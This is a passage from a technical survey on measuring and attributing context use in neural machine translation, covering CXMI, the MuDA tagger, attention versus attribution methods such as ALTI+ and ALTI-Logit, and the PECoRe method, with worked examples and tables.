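| Ellipsis | A classifier detects an omission in the English, and the target word has no English counterpart but has appeared earlier |

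Native speakers of eight languages checked the tags on 50 passages each. Between 88 and 100% of the tags fitted the definition, except for ellipsis, where 26 to 78% did. This check measures wrong tags but not missed words, and the number of tags depends on how complete the word lists are. In *A Context-aware Framework for Translation-mediated Conversations*, Pombal, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) ran MuDA on customer-service chats. It tagged 29.7% of the segments in the English-French test set but only 0.5% in the English-Korean one. Korean marks politeness throughout, so the low Korean figure is probably due more to the tagger's limitations than to the language itself.

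MuDA lets researchers score models on the tagged words alone, but P-CXMI can also be averaged over them. These are average values per word on the TED test set, for four of the 14 languages:

| Words | German | French | Spanish | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.012 | 0.353 |
| All pronouns | 0.014 | 0.021 | −0.002 | −0.009 |
| Second-person singular pronouns | 0.226 | 0.357 | −0.021 | not given |
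| Third-person singular pronouns | 0.032 | 0.030 | 0.000 | not given |
| Tagged: pronouns | 0.068 | 0.055 | −0.002 | −0.027 |
| Tagged: formality | 0.038 | 0.040 | 0.077 | 0.036 |
| Tagged: lexical cohesion | 0.003 | −0.001 | 0.011 | −0.007 |
| Tagged: ellipsis | −0.053 | 0.055 | −0.111 | 0.020 |

Japanese punctuation has one of the two highest values in the table, possibly because some translators end their subtitles with a full stop and others don't, and the previous sentence shows which style the translator uses. Context helps predict this habit, but a wrong prediction does the reader no harm. Japanese pronouns, where a wrong choice could matter, became slightly less likely with context.

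In German and French, context helps most with the second-person singular, where the translator must choose between familiar and formal address. Its effect on third-person singular pronouns such as *er* and *elle*, which most contrastive tests cover, is between a seventh and a twelfth as large, but this is an average over all such pronouns, including many whose antecedent is in the same sentence. The German pronouns that MuDA tags have more than twice the P-CXMI of third-person singular pronouns in general.

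Positive and negative values can cancel out in an average. In Spanish, context made the words tagged for formality more likely and those tagged for ellipsis less likely. The average over all tagged Spanish words was 0.018, which does not show either effect. A CXMI near zero can also come from a model that ignores context or from one that context helps and harms equally.

Overall, the researchers find higher P-CXMI on tagged words than on untagged ones, and take this as evidence that models rely on context to translate the tagged words. The difference is clear in Russian (0.056 against 0.009), but tagged words averaged lower than untagged ones in Korean (0.005 against 0.013) and Chinese (0.009 against 0.017). MuDA tags words that context could help translate, but a model may not have learned to use context for them. The search that produced the five categories was also limited by what the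 models had learned, because P-CXMI can't reveal a phenomenon if the small TED models didn't use context for it.

### English-Japanese business dialogue

Honda, Fernandes and Zerva (2023), in *Context-aware Neural Machine Translation for English-Japanese Business Scene Dialogues*, applied CXMI to Japanese, where the relationship between speakers affects many words. They fine-tuned mBART-50, a multilingual translation model, on 20,000 sentences of scripted business conversation. For target context, they used the human translation of the previous lines.

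| Context | BLEU | COMET | CXMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.04 | 0.725 | 0 |
| One source sentence | 25.87 | 0.724 | 0.32 |
| Four source sentences | 26.09 | 0.727 | 0.39 |
| One target sentence | 25.85 | 0.720 | 0.65 |
| Four target sentences | 24.96 | 0.710 | 0.88 |

The condition with the highest CXMI has the lowest BLEU. This may be because the two columns make different comparisons. BLEU in the first row comes from a separate model that the team fine-tuned on single sentences, whereas CXMI compares the same context-aware model with and without context. If learning to use context made that model worse at translating isolated sentences, CXMI would rise even if the translations did not improve. The context may also have raised the probability of the reference without changing which words the model wrote.

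On a second set of dialogues, transcripts of meetings, CXMI also grew with the amount of context. With one sentence of context, however, CXMI was 0.24 for source context and 0.07 for target context, and target context had the higher CXMI only with four sentences. The advantage that Fernandes and colleagues found for target context therefore doesn't hold for every kind of text.

Honda and colleagues also averaged P-CXMI over Japanese honorific words alone and got 0.05 to 0.07, a 5 to 7% rise in probability. These figures are per word, so they are not directly comparable to 0.32, which is per sentence. The word whose probability rose most was part of *ukagau*, a humble verb for visiting someone. In one line, an employee named Takada announces a visit to a client. The model without context produced a phrase that introduces the speaker by name, while the model given the two preceding sentences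 correctly used the humble verb.

### Adding the gain to the translation score

Sugiyama and Yoshinaga (2020), in *Context-aware Decoder for Neural Machine Translation*, turned the same kind of comparison into a way of translating. They combine an ordinary sentence-level translation model with a language model that has read whole documents in the target language. By Bayes' rule, with $c$ as the target context,

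$$p(y\mid x,c) = \frac{p(c\mid x,y)\,p(y\mid x)}{p(c\mid x)}.$$

The denominator is the same for every candidate translation $y$, so it doesn't affect the choice. If $y$ has roughly the same meaning as $x$, knowing $x$ as well adds little, and $p(c\mid y)$ can stand in for $p(c\mid x,y)$. The best translation is then the one with the highest value of

$$\log p(y\mid x) + \mathrm{PMI}(c,y).$$

The language model scores the candidate with and without the preceding sentences to compute the PMI. Under the same approximation, the P-CXMI of a translation is $\mathrm{PMI}(c,y) - \mathrm{PMI}(c,x)$. The second term measures how strongly the source sentence is already connected to the context, for example through a shared topic. Subtracting it may be one reason CXMI values are small.

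Sugiyama and Yoshinaga tested the method on English-Russian subtitles. Their contrastive test covers four phenomena, and the last column shows how often the language model's PMI picks the right answer by itself, without seeing the English sentence:

| Test | Sentence-level model | With PMI added | PMI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| References to persons | 50.0% | 86.9% | 96.8% |
| Lexical cohesion | 45.9% | 94.9% | 97.8% |
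| Noun endings after an omission | 53.2% | 78.2% | 75.8% |
| Omitted verbs | 27.0% | 77.0% | 90.6% |

PMI can do so well alone because all the options are possible translations of the source sentence in some context, so the test mainly measures how well a method picks the Russian sentence that fits the preceding Russian text. The benefit was harder to see when the system had to generate translations instead of choosing among them. BLEU was 32.4 for the sentence-level model, 32.3 when PMI was used to guide the choice of each word, and 32.9 when it was used only to rerank finished translations.

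Subtracting the score without context was essential. Adding only the probability with context gave an accuracy between 32 and 55%, because common sentences get a high probability after almost any context. A comparison with random context also supports the subtraction. With the true context, PMI was mostly positive, and its values for source sentences and their translations were correlated. With a random context this pattern disappeared, although the conditional probabilities of source and target were still correlated.

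The subtraction can also produce a very large PMI from a small absolute change in probability when a word's probability is close to zero. Such values sometimes outweighed the translation model and ruined the sentence. The fix was to flatten the language model's probabilities before taking the ratio. P-CXMI uses the same kind of ratio, so a few very improbable words can dominate its averages.

*Paying More Attention to Source Context* (2024) applies a similar subtraction to large language models, but treats the source sentence as the context. At each step, the method lowers the scores of words the model would have produced from its preceding output alone, to prevent fluent text that has little to do with the source.

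### Scoring the reference or the model's own translation

CXMI measures how much context changes the probability a model assigns to a human reference translation, which the model might never have produced itself. It can overstate the benefit of context when a word becomes ten times as likely but remains improbable, and it can miss a benefit when context leads the model to a good translation that differs from the reference. Pombal and colleagues, who fine-tuned a language model to translate chats, found that context improved quality most when P-CXMI was high, meaning that context had made the reference more probable. This is reassuring, but metrics that score the output against the same reference will tend to agree with P-CXMI simply because they share that reference.

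The alternative is to score what the model writes. In *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*, the model first translates with context, and the experimenter then force-decodes the same translation without it. The paper compares the resulting word-level values with human annotations of context-sensitive words. But scoring the model's own output changes what the measure means. If the translation $y$ is a random sample from the model with context, its expected P-CXMI is

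$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q(\cdot\mid x,C)}\left[\log\frac{q(y\mid x,C)}{q(y\mid x)}\right],$$

which is a Kullback–Leibler divergence and so can't be negative. A context that leads the model to write the wrong pronoun will usually produce a positive value as well, since the model now prefers that pronoun. P-CXMI on the reference measures benefit, in the limited sense of making one good translation more likely, while on the model's own output it measures sensitivity.

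Comparing probabilities requires access to the probability a model assigns to a given text. This is easy to get from an open model, but many commercial services return only their translation. The researchers who built MuDA could compare Google Translate and DeepL on tagged words, but could not compute CXMI for them for this reason.

Li and colleagues selected context-dependent sentences by asking GPT-5 to judge how much each sentence depends on context, instead of comparing probabilities. Their prompt defines dependence as low if context only makes the translation more natural or complete, and as medium or high if the sentence would probably be mistranslated without it. P-CXMI can't make that distinction because it counts any gain in probability, whether context makes a full stop more predictable or disambiguates a pronoun. However, GPT-5 judges only how much the sentence needs context, and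 the translation model being tested may still ignore that context.

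## Crediting a prediction to words in the context

P-CXMI measures the effect of the whole context. In the amusement-park example, it might show that the preceding sentences made *er* three times as likely, but not whether the model took the gender from the park, from the man who worked there or from some other word. Attribution methods are meant to identify the source by dividing the credit for one prediction among the words of the input. If much of the credit for *er* goes to *Vergnügungspark*, that is some evidence that the model relied on the right word.

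The quality of the evidence depends on how a method assigns credit to words in the context. Some methods use the attention weights, some measure how removing or slightly changing a word affects the prediction, and others trace the vectors from layer to layer.

### Attention and antecedents

Using attention weights takes the least extra computation, because the model calculates them anyway. They are never negative and add up to 1, so they look like shares of credit.

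Voita, Serdyukov and colleagues (2018), in *Context-Aware Neural Machine Translation Learns Anaphora Resolution*, built a model that makes it easier to justify crediting a prediction to words in the context. It translates English subtitles into Russian, and information from the previous English sentence can reach the rest of the network only through a single attention layer. Context raised BLEU from 29.5 to 30.1. Shuffling the context sentences at test time lowered it to 29.7, so most of the gain depended on having the right sentence. The gain was largest, at 4.8 BLEU, when *it* referred to a noun in the previous sentence and needed a feminine translation. It was only 0.3 when the translation had to be masculine, because the model without context tended to choose the masculine anyway.

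To test whether attention identified the antecedent, the researchers found the context word with the highest attention weight for each pronoun, averaged over the attention heads. They counted a success if that word was in the antecedent's noun phrase, as identified by CoreNLP, a standard language-analysis toolkit. For *it*, attention succeeded in 69% of cases, but picking a noun at random did equally well because most of the context sentences had only one noun. The table covers the sentences with more than one noun.

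| Pronoun | Highest attention | Last noun | First noun | Random noun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| it | 58% | 52% | 36% | 40% |
| you | 67% | 29% | 63% | 42% |
| I | 62% | 35% | 56% | 39% |

Attention beats the best simple rule for each pronoun by only four to six points. CoreNLP makes mistakes, so people checked 500 of the examples with *it*. Where they found an antecedent, attention identified it 72% of the time, compared with 54% for choosing the last noun and 77% for CoreNLP. Voita and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to link pronouns to their antecedents without being trained to.

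The same study shows why total attention is a poor measure of context use. Most of the attention to the context went to the tokens that mark the beginning and end of the sentence. The researchers suspect that the model attends to these tokens when it doesn't need information from the context, and left them out of the comparison. The model attended to the context much more when translating short sentences than long ones, but the context didn't improve BLEU more for short sentences.

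### Words that translators marked

Words other than the antecedent can also reveal a pronoun's gender. To find out which words translators use, Yin, Fernandes and colleagues (2021), in *Do Context-Aware Translation Models Pay the Right Attention?*, showed 20 professional translators English sentences from the French pronoun test by Lopes and colleagues. The translators chose between two French translations of each sentence and highlighted the words that had helped most. The resulting dataset, SCAT (Supporting Context for Ambiguous Translations), covers about 14,000 examples.

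Translators chose correctly 78.4% of the time with no context, 90.6% with the previous English sentence, 93.0% with the previous French sentence and 95.9% with five sentences in each language. They marked more words in the French context than in the English one. They most often marked the antecedent, but also marked other pronouns and determiners, which often show gender in French. Their choices varied, partly because they were told to mark only the most salient words. When two translators marked the same example, the overlap between their selections averaged 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, so no model could match all of them.

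Yin and colleagues then compared the markings with the attention of a concatenation model that received five previous sentences in each language. The table shows the share of the pronoun's attention that fell on marked words, and how many words one has to check, in descending order of attention weight, before reaching a marked one.

| Attention | Share on marked words | Words to check |
|---|---|---|
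| Encoder, between source words | 61% | 8.5 |
| Decoder, to source words | 13% | 11.3 |
| Decoder, to earlier target words | 10% | 13.5 |
| Equal weight on every word | 4% | 12.6 |

Each figure comes from the best-scoring head and layer, so a typical head would do worse. At least one encoder head clearly concentrates on the English words the translators found useful. The decoder is the only part that sees the French context, which the translators relied on more, but it has no comparable head.

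A masking test on the same model suggests that even the encoder's attention overstates the model's reliance on these words. Yin and colleagues hid parts of the context and measured contrastive accuracy, both for this model and for a version they had trained further to align its attention with the translators' markings.

| Hidden words | Original model | After attention training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 86.7% |
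| Marked words | 75.1% | 55.0% |
| A random tenth of the context | 76.0% | 80.4% |
| All context | 65.3% | 68.7% |

Hiding the marked words lowered the original model's accuracy by 7.4 points, barely more than hiding a random tenth of the context and less than half as much as hiding all of it, so the other words must have supplied much of the benefit. After attention training, hiding the marked words lowered accuracy by 31.7 points, leaving the model close to the 50% expected from guessing. Training the attention therefore changed which words the model depended on, but in the original model, a head's attention to a word was a weak indicator of how much the model depended on it. Maka and colleagues likewise found heads that had high average attention to a cue, but changing those heads' attention had little effect on accuracy.

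### Why attention is not credit

A large attention weight contributes little if the vector it multiplies is small. In *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022) examined the weight that a decoder puts on the source's end-of-sentence token, whose vector earlier work had found to be almost zero. In their German-English model, the more weight this token received, the more the decoder used the words it had already written. Heavy attention to the token was thus a way of skipping the source sentence, much as Voita and colleagues had suspected.

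Attention weights also apply to positions in the network, and the vector at a position soon represents more than its own word. By the last encoder layer of the same model, only 41% of each vector came from the word at that position, according to Ferrando and colleagues' method. A weight on the position of *park* is therefore partly a weight on the rest of its sentence. This applies even to the model with the single attention layer, because that layer receives the context after several layers of encoding.

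### Removing a word or changing it slightly

Input erasure measures credit by deleting a word. If $m_w(x)$ is the model's score for the output word $w$ and $x_{\neg s}$ is the input without word $s$, the credit of $s$ is

$$a_s = m_w(x) - m_w(x_{\neg s}).$$

Suppose *er* has a probability of 0.6, which falls to 0.2 without *Vergnügungspark*. The noun's credit is then 0.4. The score is easy to interpret, but it is unreliable when the input is redundant. If the English *park* and the German *Vergnügungspark* would each be enough by itself, deleting either one leaves the probability unchanged, and both get zero credit. Deleting a word can also leave an ungrammatical sentence, which may itself affect the probability.

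Gradient methods ask how fast the score would change if the word's input vector changed slightly. The gradient norm adds up the sizes of these changes over all the vector's components:

$$a_s = \lVert \nabla_{x_s} m_w(x) \rVert_1.$$

The size of the gradient can't be negative, so it shows that the prediction is sensitive to a word but not in which direction. A variant called gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the word's vector and keeps the sign. Both measures describe only the effect of tiny changes, and large changes can have quite different effects. Maka and colleagues saw this when they varied an attention weight from 0.01 to 0.99. The gradient for that weight sometimes changed sign on individual examples, although the average over the test set behaved more regularly.

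### ALTI+: following credit through the layers

ALTI+ is the method that Ferrando and colleagues introduced in the 2022 paper, and it avoids both deletion and gradients. It uses the fact that the output of an attention layer at position $i$ is a sum of vectors, one from each input position $j$, plus a constant. Call the output $\tilde{x}_i$ and the part from position $j$ $T_i(x_j)$. The closer a part is to the whole, the more credit it gets:

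$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max\left(0,\ \lVert \tilde{x}_i \rVert_1 - \lVert \tilde{x}_i - T_i(x_j) \rVert_1\right)}{\sum_k \max\left(0,\ \lVert \tilde{x}_i \rVert_1 - \lVert \tilde{x}_i - T_i(x_k) \rVert_1\right)}.$$

The notation $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's components. Suppose three words contribute $(3,1)$, $(2,0)$ and $(-1,1)$, which add up to an output of $(4,2)$. The output's size is 6, and the contributions are at distances of 2, 4 and 6 from it. Subtracting each distance from the output's size gives 4, 2 and 0, so the words get two thirds, one third and none of the credit. The third word pulled the output in a different direction from the other two, but the credit scores don't count this effect.

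ALTI+ extends credit from one layer to the whole network by multiplying the credits along each path and adding the products. If the last layer takes 0.6 of its credit from position A and 0.4 from position B, and *park* accounts for 0.7 of A and 0.1 of B, then *park* gets $0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.46$. In a model with an encoder and a decoder, the paths lead back to both the source and the target words already written, and the credits across both add up to 1.

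Some evidence suggests that these credits reflect what a model does. Ferrando and colleagues inserted a meaningless token into the partial translation, which sometimes caused the model to write fluent text unrelated to the source. In those cases, the source's share of the credit dropped sharply.

ALTI+ stops at the decoder's last vector and leaves out the softmax, the step that turns this vector into a probability for each word. As Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge, it therefore can't explain why the model predicted one word rather than another. This is a serious limitation for pronouns, because the antecedent gets the same credit whether the next word is *er*, *sie* or *es*.

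### ALTI-Logit: credit for a particular word

A later method, from *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023), fills this gap by tracing a predicted word's logit back to the input words. The logit is the word's score before the softmax, and each layer adds to it or subtracts from it. The method divides each attention layer's contribution among the positions it came from, then uses the ALTI credits to divide each position's share among the input words. In the paper's example, two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit of the next word. The input word *upon* accounts for half of the first and a quarter of the second, so its credit is $10 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 4 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 6$.

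The credits can be negative. Subtracting those for *sie* from those for *er* shows which words favoured *er* over *sie*. The credits don't add up to the whole logit. Each layer also has a feed-forward block, which processes every position separately, and ALTI-Logit doesn't trace that block's contribution back to the input, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains.

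Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI-Logit on English grammar, where a known word determines the correct answer, as when the subject *report* requires *has*, not *have*. ALTI-Logit ranked the deciding word higher than erasure and the gradient methods did. In the example they print, the gradient norm, gradient × input and erasure all failed to pick out *report* and gave different results from one another.

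This comparison assumes that the model uses the word a grammarian would pick, so it tests plausibility, not faithfulness. The researchers also found that the word that determines the verb form had usually contributed less when the model preferred the wrong form, which is closer to a test of faithfulness. They still recommend the method only as a debugging tool, alongside others.

### Attribution shares in small translation models

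Once every input word has a score, the attribution share of a set of words $S$ is its part of the total over the whole input $X$:

$$\mathrm{AP}(S) = 100\% \times \frac{\sum_{t\in S} a_t}{\sum_{t\in X} a_t}.$$

If *park* scores 1, *Vergnügungspark* 2, the rest of the context 37 and the current sentence 10, the antecedent's share is 3/50, or 6%, and the context's share is 40/50, or 80%.

Mohammed and Niculae (2024) computed these shares with ALTI+ for the ambiguous pronouns in ContraPro. They used the small models from their random-token test, with five previous sentences in each language, and left out items whose antecedent was in the current sentence. For French, they repeated the analysis with the words translators marked in SCAT. The sentence-level model again had unfamiliar context joined to its input.

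| Test and model | Antecedent or marked words | All context | Current sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, sentence-level with context | 1.69% | 89.71% | 10.29% |
| German, concatenation | 2.86% | 78.09% | 21.91% |
| German, multi-encoder | 0.07% | 2.36% | 97.64% |
| French, sentence-level with context | 3.57% | 84.38% | 15.62% |
| French, concatenation | 2.59% | 76.19% | 23.81% |
| French, multi-encoder | 0.25% | 3.07% | 96.93% |
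| SCAT, sentence-level with context | 1.25% | 87.12% | 12.88% |
| SCAT, concatenation | 1.03% | 74.23% | 25.77% |
| SCAT, multi-encoder | 0.53% | 2.49% | 97.50% |

The multi-encoder result is the easiest to interpret. Almost none of the credit for the model's predictions goes to context, which fits the earlier finding that random tokens made no difference to its translations. Two very different tests therefore suggest that this model makes little use of context.

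Mohammed and Niculae also conclude that the automatic antecedent labels can replace human markings, because the models rank similarly on both. The order is the same, but the size of the gaps between models differs. In French, the concatenation model's share is ten times the multi-encoder model's with the automatic labels, but only twice as large with the human ones. This may be because translators sometimes marked words in the pronoun's own sentence, as *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* notes. If any of those words remained in the analysis, they would inflate the multi-encoder model's share most, since nearly all its credit goes to words in the current sentence.

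### How much credit length alone would give

A context share of 78% is less than context would get if every word received equal credit and all sentences were the same length. The input contains five context sentences for every current one, so the equal-credit share would be 5/6, or 83%. The actual equal-credit share is probably higher, because the model has not yet written the rest of the current translation when it reaches the pronoun. If the pronoun is the first word, the input consists of ten context sentences, five in each language, and one current sentence, which makes the equal-credit share 91%.

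By this standard, the concatenation model gives context less than an equal share. This is reasonable, since the current sentence contains most of what the model has to translate. The sentence-level model given unfamiliar context comes closest to an equal share, at 90%, but translates worst, with a BLEU of 3.5. A high context share can mean that a model fails to distinguish the sentence it should translate from the ones around it.

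Mohammed and Niculae draw a similar lesson and recommend looking at the antecedent's share instead, but that share also depends on length. Sentences in German ContraPro average about 8.5 words. If the English ones are similar and the antecedent is one word in each language, it is 2 of roughly 95 to 100 words, so equal credit for every word would give it about 2%. Its measured share is 2.86% in the concatenation model (about 1.4 times as much), 1.69% in the sentence-level model (slightly less) and 0.07% in the multi-encoder model (far less). These are rough estimates, but they suggest the antecedent receives little more credit than an average word, even in the model whose pronouns improved most with context.

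The ranking also depends on what one divides by. This table gives the antecedent's or marked words' share as a percentage of the credit that went to context:

| Model | German | French | SCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-level with context | 1.9% | 4.2% | 1.4% |
| Concatenation | 3.7% | 3.4% | 1.4% |
| Multi-encoder | 3.0% | 8.1% | 21.3% |

In French, the multi-encoder model now ranks first. It gives little credit to context, but that credit is more concentrated on the antecedent than in the other models, even though context didn't improve its French pronouns. Marked words in the current sentence may inflate the SCAT figure, but they shouldn't inflate the figure for the automatic labels, because those items have their antecedent in an earlier sentence. A model can focus on the relevant context words and still use them too little to improve its pronouns.

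### Language models and the order of the prompt

Mohammed and Niculae (2025) applied ALTI-Logit and input erasure to five language models: EuroLLM-9B and the 7B versions of Llama-2, TowerBase, TowerInstruct and ALMA. They used 2,000 ContraPro items, gave each model the two previous sentences with their human translations, and force-decoded the reference up to the pronoun. With both methods, the antecedent's share was smallest in EuroLLM and TowerInstruct, the best translators of the five. The share of the context as a whole was largest in TowerInstruct, though. They otherwise found no striking differences between the models. They take the low antecedent shares as a sign that language models need training to focus on the relevant part of the context.

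The agreement between two methods with different weaknesses makes the ranking more credible, but it doesn't show that a small share is too small. If credit were spread equally, two sentence pairs of context would get between 67 and 80% of the total, depending on how far into the sentence the pronoun comes, and somewhat less if the labels in the prompt were also counted. The antecedent's share also depends on where the noun is and how many pieces the model's vocabulary splits it into.

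Position can have a large effect on credit. In *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation*, Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins (2024) used ALTI on Llama-2 and Tower models with five example translations in the prompt. The examples were shuffled, so if position had no effect, the first example should have had the highest credit about 20% of the time. In the models not trained on parallel text, it had the highest credit in over 95% of cases. A task description placed before the examples received little credit, so being first in the prompt does not explain the result by itself.

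To see whether usefulness could outweigh position, the researchers replaced the last example with a copy of the test sentence and its correct translation. This greatly reduced the preference for the first example in the Tower models trained on parallel text. In the other models, the first example still received the most credit far more often than expected by chance, although the answer was in the last one. The researchers suggest that the first example also indicates which languages and output format to use. That would be a real contribution, but one unrelated to the sentence's meaning. In most ContraPro items, the antecedent is one sentence back, so it is in the last pair before the current sentence. If document prompts show the same preference for the first pair, the antecedent's position alone would lower its share of the credit.

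Zaranis and colleagues also found that the examples received much more credit for Llama-2's predictions than for those of the Tower models, whereas Mohammed and Niculae found the largest context share in TowerInstruct. The two studies used different prompts, data and attribution methods, so neither result refutes the other. A model's measured reliance on context evidently depends on these choices.

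Extreme shares can still be informative. In one of Zaranis and colleagues' examples, Tower ignored the source sentence and copied the translation from the first example, and the source sentence received about a quarter as much credit as the example's source text. They tested whether a low source share could identify such failures in general, using a measure on which 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Tower scored 97.3 from German into English and 88.7 from English into Russian. Llama-2 scored 52.3 from English into Russian, because its failures were usually not copies.

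### Credit for helping and credit for harming

An attribution share counts influence toward a wrong translation as well as a right one. If a model wrongly treats *Vergnügungspark* as feminine and writes *sie*, the noun may receive as much credit as it would have for the correct *er*. With ALTI+, the two amounts are identical by construction.

ALTI-Logit and erasure produce signed scores, but the share formula assumes that no score is negative, so one has to remove the signs first, and the method changes the result. Suppose the credits for *er* are +3 for the antecedent, −2 for a feminine noun elsewhere in the context, +1 for the rest of the context and +4 for the current sentence. If one sets negative scores to zero, context gets 4 out of 8, or 50%. If one uses their absolute values, context gets 6 out of 10, or 60%, because the feminine noun adds to the context share even though its score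 counts against the correct pronoun.

A contrastive score is better suited to the question because it measures how much each word favoured *er* over *sie*, rather than how much it contributed to *er* alone. The effect of words that make any pronoun more likely therefore cancels out. *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* uses contrastive gradients to trace context-sensitive words to their cues.

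### Fairer baselines

Both early studies of attention compared their scores with a simple baseline. Voita and colleagues used the last noun, and Yin and colleagues used equal weights. Mohammed and Niculae compare the shares only between models, so it remains unclear whether any share is high.

The simplest correction is to divide a set's share of the credit by its share of the words:

$$R(S) = \frac{\mathrm{AP}(S)/100\%}{|S|/|X|}.$$

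A value of 1 means equal credit per word. This removes the effect of length, but not the effects of position or word type. For example, nouns may receive more credit than articles in every sentence, whether or not a pronoun refers to them.

A stricter baseline is the credit given to an irrelevant noun in the same context, at a similar distance and of a different gender. If the antecedent gets no more credit than this noun, its share reflects only its position and the fact that it is a noun. A better test uses the same context twice and makes each noun the antecedent in turn. After "The cat ate the cookie", the German for "It was hungry" needs *sie*, for *die Katze*, while "It was stale" needs *er*, for *der Keks*. Because the context is identical, its length and the nouns' position and word type can't explain a difference in credit. If the model relies on the antecedent, changing "hungry"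 to "stale" should move credit from "cat" to "cookie" and change the pronoun from *sie* to *er*.

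## Finding context-sensitive words and tracing each to its cue

Before using an attribution method, an experimenter has to choose an output word to explain. In ContraPro that word is always the pronoun, but in an ordinary document nobody has marked which translated words depended on context. P-CXMI can find candidates, but it doesn't show which context words were responsible. Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues combined the two kinds of measurement in *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*. Their method, PECoRe (Plausibility Evaluation of Context Reliance), searches a translation for context-sensitive words and then traces each one to its cues, the context words that influenced it.

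### The two steps

In the paper's main example, an English speaker asks whether some people are at the hotel. When the model is given the preceding sentences, it translates the question as "Sont-elles à l'hôtel?", using the feminine word for *they*. Without them, it produces "Ils sont à l'hôtel?", which uses the masculine word and a different word order.

The first step finds the context-sensitive words:

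1. The model translates with context and produces "Sont-elles à l'hôtel?"
2. It force-decodes the same French sentence without context.
3. At each position, PECoRe compares the two probability distributions over the next word and computes a score for the difference.
4. It flags the words whose scores are well above the average for the sentence.

Suppose it flags *elles*. The second step looks for the cue:

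1. PECoRe keeps the words before *elles*, which here are just "Sont-", and checks what the model would write next without context. The answer is *ils*.
2. An attribution method divides the credit for the difference between the two predictions among the context words.
3. PECoRe pairs *elles* with the context words that receive unusually high credit.

Force-decoding is necessary because the two free translations don't align word for word. The second word is *elles* in one and *sont* in the other, so comparing them position by position would be meaningless.

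It also means that PECoRe finds only direct effects. In another example, context led a model to translate "goods" as the masculine *biens* instead of the feminine *marchandises*, and a later participle changed from *taxées* to *taxés* to agree. PECoRe flagged *biens* but not *taxés*, because once *biens* is in the sentence, the model can predict a masculine participle without the context.

### Four scores for the first step

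Write $p_C(w)$ for the probability of a word $w$ with context and $p_0(w)$ for its probability without, both after the same preceding words. One candidate score is P-CXMI, the logarithm of $p_C/p_0$ for the word the model wrote. Another is the likelihood ratio,

$$\mathrm{LR} = \frac{p_C(w)}{p_C(w)+p_0(w)},$$

which is 0.5 if context makes no difference. The third is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions, which takes in every word of the vocabulary $V$:

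$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_{w\in V} p_C(w)\,\log\frac{p_C(w)}{p_0(w)}.$$

Suppose context raises the probability of *elles* from 0.1 to 0.7, lowers that of *ils* from 0.8 to 0.2, and leaves all other probabilities unchanged. The likelihood ratio for *elles* is then 0.88, its P-CXMI is 1.95 nats, and the KL divergence is 1.08 nats.

The likelihood ratio ranks words in the same order as P-CXMI because both increase with $p_C/p_0$. The two can still flag different words, because the likelihood ratio compresses large differences and the threshold depends on how the scores are spread.

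KL divergence can rank words differently from P-CXMI. At each position, it is the average P-CXMI of all the words the model could write there, weighted by their probability with context. Suppose the model writes *elles*, which has a probability of 0.5 with or without context, while context raises *celles-ci* (these ones) from 0.1 to 0.4 and lowers *ils* from 0.4 to 0.1. The P-CXMI of *elles* is zero, but the KL divergence is 0.42 nats, because context affected the choice between masculine and feminine without making *elles* more likely.

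The last candidate is the share of a word's attribution that goes to the context, computed from the sizes of the gradients. It doesn't measure whether the word would have been different without the context.

### Four ways to find the cue

Two of the methods that Sarti and colleagues compared for the second step use gradients. One takes the gradient of $p_C(\hat y)-p_0(\hat y)$, where $\hat y$ is the flagged word, and the other takes the gradient of the KL divergence. Both methods score each context word by the size of the gradient with respect to its input vector.

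The difference between them is larger than it looks. Since $p_0$ comes from an input without the context, changing a context word can't affect it. The first gradient is therefore just the gradient of $p_C(\hat y)$, and the contrast with the context-free prediction disappears. For the KL divergence, the gradient with respect to a context word $c$ works out as

$$\nabla_c D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_{w\in V}\log\frac{p_C(w)}{p_0(w)}\;\nabla_c\,p_C(w).$$

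Here the contrast remains as a set of weights. In the example with *elles* at 0.7, *elles* has a weight of 1.95 and *ils* has a weight of −1.39, so a context word gets the most credit if changing it would move probability between the two.

Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, later adapted PECoRe to question answering, where a language model answers from documents retrieved by a search. They kept the contrast in a different way. They subtracted the probability of the context-free alternative from that of the flagged word, with the context in the input for both, and took the gradient of the difference.

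The other two methods use attention weights. The first averages them over all heads and layers. The second uses only the head that best matches human labels on the data set being tested. Choosing that head requires the labels, so the second method's results are a best case. Like ALTI+, neither method accounts for which word the model generates next.

### Agreement with human labels

To evaluate both steps, the researchers needed texts in which people had marked both the context-sensitive words and their cues. They used 250 pronoun examples from SCAT, the subtitle data marked by translators, and the 400 handwritten examples in DiscEvalMT. They first had to clean SCAT, because some markings were malformed and in a few examples the marked pronoun was part of another word, such as the "it" in "hit". They kept only examples with a cue in an earlier sentence.

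Half of DiscEvalMT tests word choice. In "Hand me that bow", for example, the right French word for "bow" is *arc* if the previous sentence is about shooting and *ruban* if it is about wrapping a present. Two annotators marked the cues, and their markings overlapped by 97% on the pronoun items and 90% on word choice.

The three English-French models were a small and a large OpusMT model and the multilingual mBART-50, all fine-tuned to use up to four previous sentences. PECoRe analyses a model's own translation, but the labels were made for the reference translation, so the researchers used alignment software to transfer them to the model's translation. This software sometimes makes mistakes.

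The main measure was macro F1. Suppose a method flags two words in a ten-word sentence and people marked only one of them. Its precision is 50% and its recall is 100%, so its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.67. The F1 score for the words that should stay unflagged is 0.94. Macro F1 is the average of these two scores, 0.80. A method that flagged nothing would still get 0.47.

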